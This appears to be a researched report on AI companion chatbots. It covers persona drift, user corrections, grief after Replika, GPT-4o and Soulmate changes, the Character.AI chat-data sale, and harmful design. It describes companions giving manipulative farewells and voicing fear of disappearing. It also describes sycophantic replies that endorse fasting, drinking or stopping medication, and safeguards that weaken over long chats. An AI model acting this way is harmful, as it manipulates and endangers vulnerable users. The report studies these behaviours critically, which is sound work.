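If a user writes "don't make jokes about my weight", the 70th message after it will push the instruction out of the context window. That is 35 exchanges, which a heavy user could get through in an evening. At 100 tokens a message, an argument of average length in the Minion study would fill about a third of the window.

A correction can also weaken while it is still in the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a study of how models lose an assigned role, reviews earlier experiments. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, or about 16 messages. They suggested that the model gives the original instruction less weight as the conversation gets longer. Yan and colleagues found the same year that models gradually lost track of limits users had set and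 returned to their default behaviour.

In the experiments described in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off, and short reminders of the goal reduced it. The experiments used rewriting tasks and simulated users, so the result may not apply fully to an emotional role-play that lasts for months. If it does, repeating instructions is a sensible strategy, but the operator's software could do this instead of the user. Inserting a 30-token reminder before every reply would use less than 0.4% of an 8,000-token context window.

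Saving the correction as a memory has much the same effect, if the software retrieves it when it is relevant. Users have developed their own versions of this. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people who keep documents of shared memories for their companions and must regularly remove outdated material because space is limited. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, quotes a tip to have the companion describe its own style, then save the description and paste it into the custom instructions "whenever things drift".

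*A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares the memory systems of AI companions and assistants, found that some record what the user said, while others also record the software's conclusions about the user, which may be wrong and which the user may never have confirmed. In most of the systems, correcting or deleting a memory does not remove the record immediately. A user could therefore correct the chatbot in conversation while an old record that contradicts the correction still influences its replies.

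### Why one low rating changes so little

Nine of Fan and colleagues' interviewees gave low ratings, and some wrote detailed reasons. One hoped that "good users" could improve the chatbot for everyone. Rating is the only one of the seven strategies aimed directly at the shared model, but it is also the one individual users have the least control over.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that users rate a million replies in a month and the company picks 50,000 of them at random for fine-tuning. Each rating has a 5% chance of being picked, and one that is picked is only one example in 50,000. Ratings may also conflict, because a sneer that gets one star from someone looking for comfort might get five from someone who chose to talk to a villain. Any improvement will arrive only when the company releases the newly trained model, which may be long after the conversation is over.

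Many similar ratings can have an effect, as one interviewee suspected, if the company uses them and treats the behaviour as a fault. A written complaint may do more than a star rating if an employee reads it and changes a filter or an instruction.

### Teenagers' accounts

Two studies of Reddit posts, both involving researchers at Drexel University, describe what correcting a chatbot is like for teenagers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from r/CharacterAI, the main forum for Character.AI users, by people who indicated that they were 13 to 17. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", so the posts are mostly about heavy use rather than correcting the chatbot.

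The posts do show why leaving a badly behaved companion can be difficult. Teenagers described a strong attachment to their characters in 43 posts (14%) and frustration that they could not cut down in 60 (19%). Another 15 posts described quitting and then going back. One teenager who had deleted the app still thought about the characters every day and had a feeling of having abandoned them.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* covers far more material, with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, and has more detail on correction. A language model judged which posts teenagers had probably written, so the users' ages are less certain. One user set up a character as a parent, but it kept turning the relationship sexual. Others had to edit the chatbot's messages to stop unwanted advances. Another had to keep reminding a character of things it forgot. The researchers call remembering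 on the companion's behalf a form of emotional labour.

The two studies are not fully independent. They share two authors and similar search terms, and 2,254 of the 3,930 posts in the larger study (57%) came from r/CharacterAI. Some posts may well appear in both studies, but even if all 318 posts in the smaller one did, they would make up only 8% of the larger collection, so most of its material is new. It is safest to treat the studies as overlapping evidence from one research group and, to a large extent, one forum.

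### The controls that researchers propose

The larger study proposes a layer of software around the model, which its authors call a companion harness. It would give users six controls over what the system stores about them and the relationship:

- *Inspect* would show users what the system has stored.
- *Correct* would let them change a record that is wrong.
- *Delete* would remove a record they no longer want.
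- *Transfer* would move chosen memories and character traits to another model or service.
- *Pause* would stop new interaction without deleting anything.
- *Reset* would clear selected parts of the relationship's history.

Several of these features would make the seven strategies less burdensome. With a selective reset, a user could remove a bad argument without losing three months of conversation. A user who could inspect the chatbot's memory might find an old note that was causing a problem, and a saved correction would still apply after it had left the context window. Transfer could also help people who try to rebuild a companion after an update.

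These controls still require the user to notice the problem and fix it. The proposed harness would go further by also comparing each reply with the user's chosen role and boundaries before sending it. If that worked, a user who had set up a parent character would not have to catch every sexual message.

Nobody has yet tested the complete design. The researchers suggest comparing the same companion with and without the harness, and comparing user-controlled memory with company-controlled memory. They also warn that a greater sense of ownership could deepen a user's attachment or make a loss feel more personal. A check before each reply could also fail, since it would probably rely on another model that can misread a story.

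### When correction is part of the fun

Many people enjoy shaping a companion, and for them rewriting its lines is part of the entertainment. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees willingly wrote a 1,000-word introduction for a character and published it for others. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied 22,374 discussions from r/CharacterAI and describe users as both performers and directors, who act in a scene and decide how it should go.

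Users also disagree about which lines need rewriting. One interviewee, who had chosen to talk to a playboy character, thought some of his prejudices fit the role and didn't mind them. Another, chatting with a character from Chinese history, wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality. A company that removed every such remark would spoil stories that people had chosen. Many of the complaints that Xiao and colleagues collected were about heavy-handed filters and deleted messages. The best argument for letting users make corrections themselves is that the company often doesn't know what they want from a scene.

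The same edit becomes safety work when the user is trying to stop something that hurts or frightens them. Xiao and colleagues count a conflict as harmful if the user described it as distressing or as crossing a boundary, and leave out arguments that were part of a game. They argue that in the harmful cases the user is doing "unilateral safety work", because the chatbot can't reliably remember their agreements or be accountable for breaking them.

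That test works well for research, but a company can't know what a user is thinking, and a line of dialogue may look the same in both cases. The company can look at what the user does next. Someone who rewrites an insult to make it wittier is probably enjoying the story, while someone who steps out of character to ask the chatbot to stop has clearly said what they want. If they have to ask again, the first correction didn't work.

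Fan and colleagues favour giving users more control, but they see further problems with relying on them. People with technical knowledge or emotional energy to spare are more likely to succeed in correcting a chatbot, so those with less of either may be left with the worst behaviour. The researchers also worry that biased replies could come to seem normal after long exposure, and that companies could use their customers' efforts as an excuse to do less. They conclude that users' involvement in correcting chatbots should be voluntary, and that it may be better to limit or withdraw a system that needs constant correction than to keep repairing it.

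## What happens to users when a company changes or closes their chatbot?

A single update can undo months that a user spent shaping and correcting a companion chatbot, and a company can end the companion by closing the service. Some users grieve, and researchers have found more suicidal language in users' forums after such changes. They know much less about how many people feel this distress, how long it lasts and which remedies help.

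### Replika in early 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The regulator gave Luka, the company behind Replika, 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

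Luka strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for everyone without announcing the change beforehand. This included adults in other countries who paid for the feature through a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. A companion that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". People who didn't subscribe also wrote that their companion's personality had changed.

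Users did not know why their companions had changed or whether the change was permanent. Some wrote that they were "in crisis" or described heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored.

### Is it still the same companion?

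De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to *identity discontinuity*, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after an update. They used the removal as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare the periods before and after an event they don't control.

One study covered 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. After February 3, the number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or around a Replika update in June 2023, so the season and routine complaints about updates probably don't explain the rise. Posts with phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321,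 which suggests that many users were also angry about money.

The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it completely. The researchers also read 100 posts labelled as showing serious mental health effects. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed the changes. Counting the labelled posts would therefore overstate the number of people in serious trouble.

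Negative posts stayed unusually common on all but one day through the end of February, when the data stop. The study therefore can't show when the distress ended or whether the March restoration relieved it. It also covers only people who chose to post.

Two surveys suggest why the reaction was so strong. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their relationship with the companion as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though a close family member ranked higher. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. The users expected to be about equally disappointed to lose Replika or a favourite app, but to mourn Replika more. Both surveys reached unusually devoted users, and Replika's chief executive helped to distribute the second. Strong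 attachment is not in itself an illness, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, cautions that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran two experiments with users of various companion apps, 320 in the first and 302 in the second. Each participant imagined one version of an update and rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

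| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to return to the old version | 16 |
| First | Companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| First | Companion becomes cold, with an option to return | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds at once | 40 |

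The option to return reduced mourning by about 12 points in the cold condition, but mourning remained far above the level for an unchanged companion. In the second experiment, participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, yet they still mourned more than people who imagined no change. A company therefore can't assume that a technical improvement will be harmless. Because participants were randomly assigned to imagine different updates, the experiments show cause and effect more clearly than the Reddit posts do. But the updates were imaginary, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

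A survey of real users is consistent with this. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, reports that soon after Replika's change, users who felt more strongly that their chatbot was no longer the same also mourned more and had worse mental health. This is a correlation, and people who were already unwell may have been more sensitive to the change.

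It is less clear which changes make a companion seem like a stranger. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that people give most weight to details particular to their companion, such as a shared joke or a familiar way of offering comfort. Software that shortens a long history to "the user likes to be comforted" would lose the story behind that fact. Ru's theory is mainly about robots, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

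### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The same problem arises with general assistants. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o, which some ChatGPT users had come to regard as a partner. *Large Language Lovers* examines their reaction on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members. The study, from the University of Toronto, draws on 41,867 posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews.

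Researchers scored Reddit texts for how pleasant they were and how much control they expressed, then compared the daily trends before and after GPT-5's release. Both scores had been rising but began to fall after the release. Pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day. The scores changed only slightly right after the release, so the mood appears to have worsened gradually. About a third of the discussion was about model changes or ways of coping with them.

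The way the team collected posts may explain part of this reversal. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so between October and December 2025 the researchers collected the highest-rated and newest posts, then added others by the same users. The newest posts probably all date from after the release, while the earlier period would depend more on popular posts, which may have been more cheerful to begin with. The trend analysis also had no comparison forum and can't separate the effects of the new model from those of other changes, such as stricter safety rules.

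In interviews and survey answers, participants said they missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, and one survey respondent described a companion as "lobotomized". Many tried to restore the chatbot's old manner by saving accounts of the relationship in memory documents, writing custom instructions, and repeating phrases from earlier chats. One used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering a safety response.

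Other users copied their documents and instructions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat, or to a model on their own computer. This moves the text but not the model that produced the companion's replies. A participant who moved to Grok found that the replies had the same content as before but were "maybe a little less poetic". Some chatbots had produced messages about being afraid of disappearing, which put pressure on users to make the move.

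Some people preferred the new model, although others mourned the change. One respondent was glad that their companion was no longer "mindlessly sycophantic", meaning it had stopped flattering them and agreeing with everything. Another found the less overblown style "far better".

The survey and interviews cannot show which group is larger. The team discarded most of its 502 survey responses as spam or poor quality. It recruited participants through companion communities and TikTok, and 11 of the 13 interviewees were women. People who accepted GPT-5 without much thought, or who gave up their companion, were unlikely to volunteer.

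### Soulmate closes

When a service closes, users have no old version to return to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 changes and closures across 19 services. It reports that Soulmate's operator announced the app's closure in 2023 about a week in advance and offered users no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export their chats.

Communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users about the closure of the chatbot Soulmate. Most described a complicated loss, often as a death, and tried to recreate their companion on other platforms. These volunteers may not be typical of Soulmate's users.

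### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

A new owner can keep companions running, but it also receives users' private conversations. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and then offered substantially all of its assets for sale. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court approved rules for an auction on November 4.

The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, has raised concerns about the potential sale of Character.AI chats. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. The filing also quoted a chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission", a promise many users would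 have no reason to doubt.

The first bidder for the app and its user data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million, and that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

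Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject a sale that included Character.AI users' chat histories. By their account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the histories came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and were each linked to a user's profile. They said the data also contained risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell" personal information. An earlier coalition of 39 states and the District had set nine conditions for any sale, but the draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

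North Carolina's attorney general said the court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman advises the judge, who can restrict or block the sale.

Character.ai's bankruptcy auction took place on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. The court still has to approve the sales, and the hearing is due on December 7 and 8, 2026.

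Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

That exclusion answers an important part of the objection, if the company knows who its young users are. It may count children who gave a false age as adults. The company also did not say in its announcement whether it would delete or keep the minors' records.

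The sale has a benefit for adults. If the court blocked it and no other buyer took over, active users could lose their companions, as Soulmate's users did. But with the sale, a company they did not choose would gain access to their most private conversations.

### When a safety change causes distress

Companies often disrupt companions for safety reasons. Do and colleagues attribute 15 of their 30 events at least partly to safety, the law or other companies' rules, 11 to business reasons and 5 to technical development, with one event counted twice. In six of the 30, companies removed a feature or narrowed what users could talk about, all for safety or legal reasons. They gave adequate notice in none of these cases and any practical help in only one.

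The researchers measured the reaction using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of the events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They adjusted for trends in three forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, which the events did not affect. Language associated with anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately, and language about grief became more intense. On several measures, the reaction was worse when users lost something their relationship depended on, or when the company gave them no help with the transition.

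These results don't apply to every update. Apart from complete losses of a service or companion, the list included only events where there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, so it left out changes that people accepted. The software that rated emotional content may sometimes misclassify talk of a companion's "death" as talk of the user's own. Two weeks is also too short to show lasting harm.

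A restriction can upset people and still be justified. Before Luka removed erotic role-play, reviewers had complained of sexual advances that continued after they refused, and some said they were minors. The removal may have protected such users, but posts by people who missed the feature would not show that benefit. None of these studies measured the harm that a restriction prevented, so they can't establish whether it did more good than harm.

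Luka's response to the Italian order provides evidence about how companies carry out restrictions. De Freitas and colleagues describe the order as being about Italian users' data and children's access to sexual content. Luka could have explained the change when it happened and looked for a way to keep sexual content available to adults who wanted it. It eventually restored the feature for earlier users, which suggests that it did not technically need to remove their companions' old behaviour permanently. But the company was facing a large fine and had little time, and a quick restriction may have seemed the safest way to comply.

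Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was more gradual. The company announced it in October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and pressure from lawsuits and regulators. It first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access by late November. Even so, Do and colleagues cite research in which some users found the loss highly distressing. Letting teenagers return would have defeated the purpose of the ban, so the company could only try to make losing access easier for them.

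### Notice, gradual change, export and deletion

Warning users in advance is probably the cheapest remedy for companies. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. The difference was larger for people who were more attached. Researchers designed the interaction, so the effect may differ for users who have had a companion for several years.

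When a chatbot is dangerous, for example because it encourages self-harm, the company should change it immediately rather than give long notice, and explain why at the same time. Even a short message such as "the company has turned off this feature" would help, because it makes clear who made the decision, whereas "Let's change the subject" sounds like rejection by a partner.

Gradual change gives people time to adjust. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that no platform has built a deliberate ending for these relationships. Its proposals, according to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, include "sunset modes" that wind a companion down gradually. A company can also run the old and new versions side by side for a while. This costs money and leaves any faults in the old version in use, so it suits a change of style better than an urgent safety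 fix. The experiment with an option to return suggests that running both versions would reduce grief but not remove it.

*Export* lets users keep a record and try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. When Inflection turned to business customers, it gave users of its chatbot Pi a way to download their conversations. Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, went further when its funding collapsed. It introduced OpenMoxie, which was intended to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. A file of chats is less useful because it does not contain the model, and it may also lack a persona written by another user. Someone else could also find or steal the intimate messages in the file.

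Deleting user data protects people from a new owner or a data breach, but it destroys the history that attached users most want to keep. A company can reduce this conflict by letting users export their data first and then choose whether to have it transferred or deleted. It must still decide what to do with the data of people who don't answer. Most people who have ever used Character.AI are no longer active and gain little from having their chats transferred, so deleting dormant accounts after a warning would protect many people, and relatively few would lose a companion.

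Deleting the chats would not remove what the company's models had already learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of both the models and the data until it knows how the company built the models, because the company may have used information it had no right to collect. But the company is losing money every month and may not be able to keep the service running through a long pause.

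## How much of the harm comes from the way companies design and test the product?

When a company removes a feature or closes a service, it is clear who made the decision. The cause is harder to identify when a chatbot begs a user not to leave or praises a plan to skip meals. Many researchers argue that companies' design choices about persona, memory, notifications, agreeableness and payment make some harms more likely. Experiments support parts of this argument, but the claim that a chatbot's behaviour leads to lasting harm rests mostly on reasoning and individual cases.

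### Three situations to compare

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing how people are doing with how they would be doing either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

In an invented example, 10 out of 100 users of an app lose touch with their friends within a year. Only 6 would have done so if the app had been better designed, and only 4 if they had not used a companion. Design then accounts for 4 of the 10 cases and AI companionship itself for another 2. The other 4 would have happened anyway. The available studies never give all three rates for the same app.

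Knox and colleagues list 18 potentially harmful traits of AI companions, drawn from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and analyse four in detail. They link each of the four to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, training data or a decision to optimise for engagement, and to harms such as reduced autonomy or poorer relationships with other people. They present these links as hypotheses for others to test.

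### What companies build into the apps

Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, make a stronger claim, that many of the harms are "foreseeable and preventable consequences" of technical choices. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, summarises the four choices they examine:

- *Anthropomorphism* gives the chatbot human qualities, such as a voice and a face.
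- *Sycophancy* comes from training that leads the chatbot to affirm whatever the user feels, believes or does.
- *Mutual disclosure* means that the chatbot encourages users to reveal personal information and responds with an invented past of its own. Psychologists consider such exchanges a main source of intimacy between people.
- *Gamification* rewards daily use and encourages small purchases.

*Playing Games with My Heart* documents 276 "dark patterns", design features that steer or mislead users for the company's benefit, across Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, the researchers recorded a scripted walk-through of each app, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, mostly suggestive, and had at least four separate settings for turning them off. Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories, then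 showed a sales pitch when the tester tried to read them. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave the relationship a level that rose with use and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

An operator has to build a level system or a paywall, so the language model can't produce these features by accident. The same is true of the paid upgrades that Replika reviewers linked to sexual advances. But *Playing Games with My Heart* covers only a new user's first sessions and does not measure how the features affect users.

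Some of the same design choices also make a companion worth having. People feel understood when a chatbot responds attentively, remembers them and has a stable personality, but *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* warns that these qualities also strengthen attachment. It recommends that companies let users control the chatbot's memory and never have it express jealousy or distress when they leave. Companies could do both without making the chatbot forgetful or cold.

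### When a user says goodbye

Two of the traits that Knox and colleagues analyse make it harder to leave a companion. One is the *absence of natural endpoints*. Human friendships often fade when people move away or change jobs, but a chatbot can stay available indefinitely. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who stopped chatting for about a day after realising that the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user wanted to make sure the companion would be all right without them, but found no way to do so.

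The other trait is *high attachment anxiety*, which means behaving like a partner who fears being abandoned. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested this directly by examining how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

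Two of the researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested the user was leaving too soon, pleaded neediness or hinted at something the user would miss. Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%, while the sixth, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, produced none. Some of the replies classed as manipulative were mild, and "You're leaving already?" would count.

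The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot the team built with GPT-4. Each person sent a farewell, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral version was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

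| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
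| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the difference. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but that multiple is so large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. The largest increase in time was about 82 seconds.

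The hint that the chatbot had more to say kept people in the conversation mainly by making them curious, and the other replies provoked some people into answering angrily. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The team also read 250 conversations in which the person had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as they might with a human. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

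The hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit the app. A company that tested different replies and measured only time spent and cancellations would have a reason to choose the hint. The study doesn't show that any company did this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from a company's instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from an accidental effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on romantic fiction could plausibly write "don't go" without anyone instructing it to.

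The experiments also don't show serious harm. They show that paid participants who are new to the chatbot take longer to leave after a clinging reply, but not that months of such replies make lonely people more isolated or unable to quit. Knox and colleagues base their case for those later effects partly on Replika users who described feeling guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion.

### Why chatbots agree too much

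The cause of sycophancy is better understood than the reason chatbots discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye. Developers often fine-tune a model on the scores that people give its replies. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) note that people tend to like answers that confirm what they already believe. Training on these scores therefore teaches the model to agree with users as well as to give good answers.

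There is direct evidence that training choices affect this behaviour. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which further training for empathy made chatbots more likely to promote conspiracy theories and to validate users' mistaken beliefs. OpenAI demonstrated the effect of training unintentionally in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports that users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising them extravagantly, encouraging delusions or supporting a decision to stop taking medication. The people using ChatGPT had not changed in those few days, so the update is the likely cause. The posts don't show how often this happened.

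How a chatbot's agreement affects the user is less certain. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the chatbot confirms a belief, the user expresses it more strongly, and the chatbot adapts to the stronger version. They tested this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

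This makes the loop plausible, but no human participants were involved. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the effect came from those instructions. The evidence in people is mainly news reports and cases that two of the researchers have seen in their own psychiatric clinics. Those cases can't show whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot.

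### Support for dangerous plans

Companies and researchers have known for some time that companion chatbots can respond badly to people in crisis. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2024 study, also led by De Freitas, in which a small percentage of users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. The apps have changed since then. More recent tests examine whole conversations and include dangers less obvious than a suicidal message.

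The largest of these, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, collected 1,674 exchanges from Replika, as well as exchanges from Character.AI. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an "incel", a member of an online community of men who resent women for their own lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable profile for each. The simulated users first spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, because an app may behave differently on a new account. They then raised risky subjects for up to 15 turns each.

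GPT-5 assessed each reply in light of the message before it and classified 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful. However, the paper's breakdown by user type gives about 14% for Replika. The table shows how much Replika's results varied by subject.

| Simulated user and subject | Share of Replika's replies classed as harmful |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
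| Eating disorder: promising to restrict food | 56.2% |
| PTSD: using alcohol or drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| All users: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Depression: active thoughts of suicide | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four anxiety subjects | 0% |

Replika did well when the user talked openly about suicide, as you would expect if its operator had built safeguards for that subject. It did worst when the user described something dangerous as discipline or a way to cope. When one simulated user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". When another talked about drinking every night to manage flashbacks, it offered to help them keep going. A safeguard that detects only talk of suicide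 would miss both conversations.

The failures fit the idea that excessive agreement is the problem. About 91% of Replika's replies supported the user or reflected their feelings back to them. When a simulated user announced a risky plan, 72% of such replies were harmful. Replika changed the subject or set a limit in only 79 replies, one of which was harmful. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since a reply that refuses to go along with a dangerous plan is unlikely to count as encouraging it.

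The exact rates are uncertain, so the quoted conversations are stronger evidence than the percentages. The testers chose risky subjects on purpose, so the 15.2% rate of harmful replies doesn't apply to ordinary chats. For most types of user, each subject produced only a few dozen replies or fewer. The testers also checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels by hand and agreed with 86.8%, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a program that called every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time.

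### Safeguards in a long conversation

*No license required* describes a smaller test but gives more detail on how a conversation can go wrong. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, published it in January 2026. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was dissatisfied with their antidepressant and psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI.

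At first the characters warned against stopping the medication suddenly. Two of them later supported the idea and supplied a plan for reducing the dose. With one therapist character, the change went like this:

- At message 48, the user wondered about stopping, and the character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew.
- Fifteen messages later, it praised the user's wish to stop as brave.
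- At message 68, it again recommended reducing the dose slowly under a doctor's guidance.
- Twenty-nine messages after that, it provided a schedule for doing so and no longer told the user to involve a doctor.
- Later still, when the user said the psychiatrist favoured the drug, it suggested they "forget the professional advice for a moment".

The psychiatrist character resisted for longer. It insisted on professional guidance at message 56, but about 90 messages later it offered to help the user taper.

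Both characters were on Character.AI, which forbids creators to make chatbots that give medical advice. It also displayed a warning that the characters were not real professionals, but one of the five was described in its profile as a licensed therapist. Hengesbach and Winters also received emails saying that the therapy character had sent a message, with a link back to the chat. They argue that this is risky because the company encourages longer conversations, where its safeguards may be weakest.

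The test has limits. One person held five conversations and kept returning to medication, and nobody repeated the conversations to see how often the same thing would happen. But OpenAI has described the same problem in its own products, writing in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

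### Why a single message is a poor test

In the simplest safety test, a tester sends the chatbot one worrying message and checks the reply. Both characters that later supplied a dosing plan would have passed, because they responded cautiously when the user first mentioned stopping the medication.

After 100 messages, the conversation may include dozens of sympathetic replies about how bad the drug makes the user feel. Because the model generates a likely continuation of that conversation, it may well agree again, even if it would have refused at the start. This process, which can also weaken a user's correction, here weakens the company's safeguard.

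Some replies are harmful only because of what came before them. "I'll support you in sticking to your plan" is a good reply to someone who plans to go running but a harmful one to someone who plans to fast. Testers can't distinguish these cases if they read only the reply or send the chatbot a message without the earlier conversation.

Long conversations also provide more opportunities for failure, even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose every reply has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation with 100 replies is

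1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

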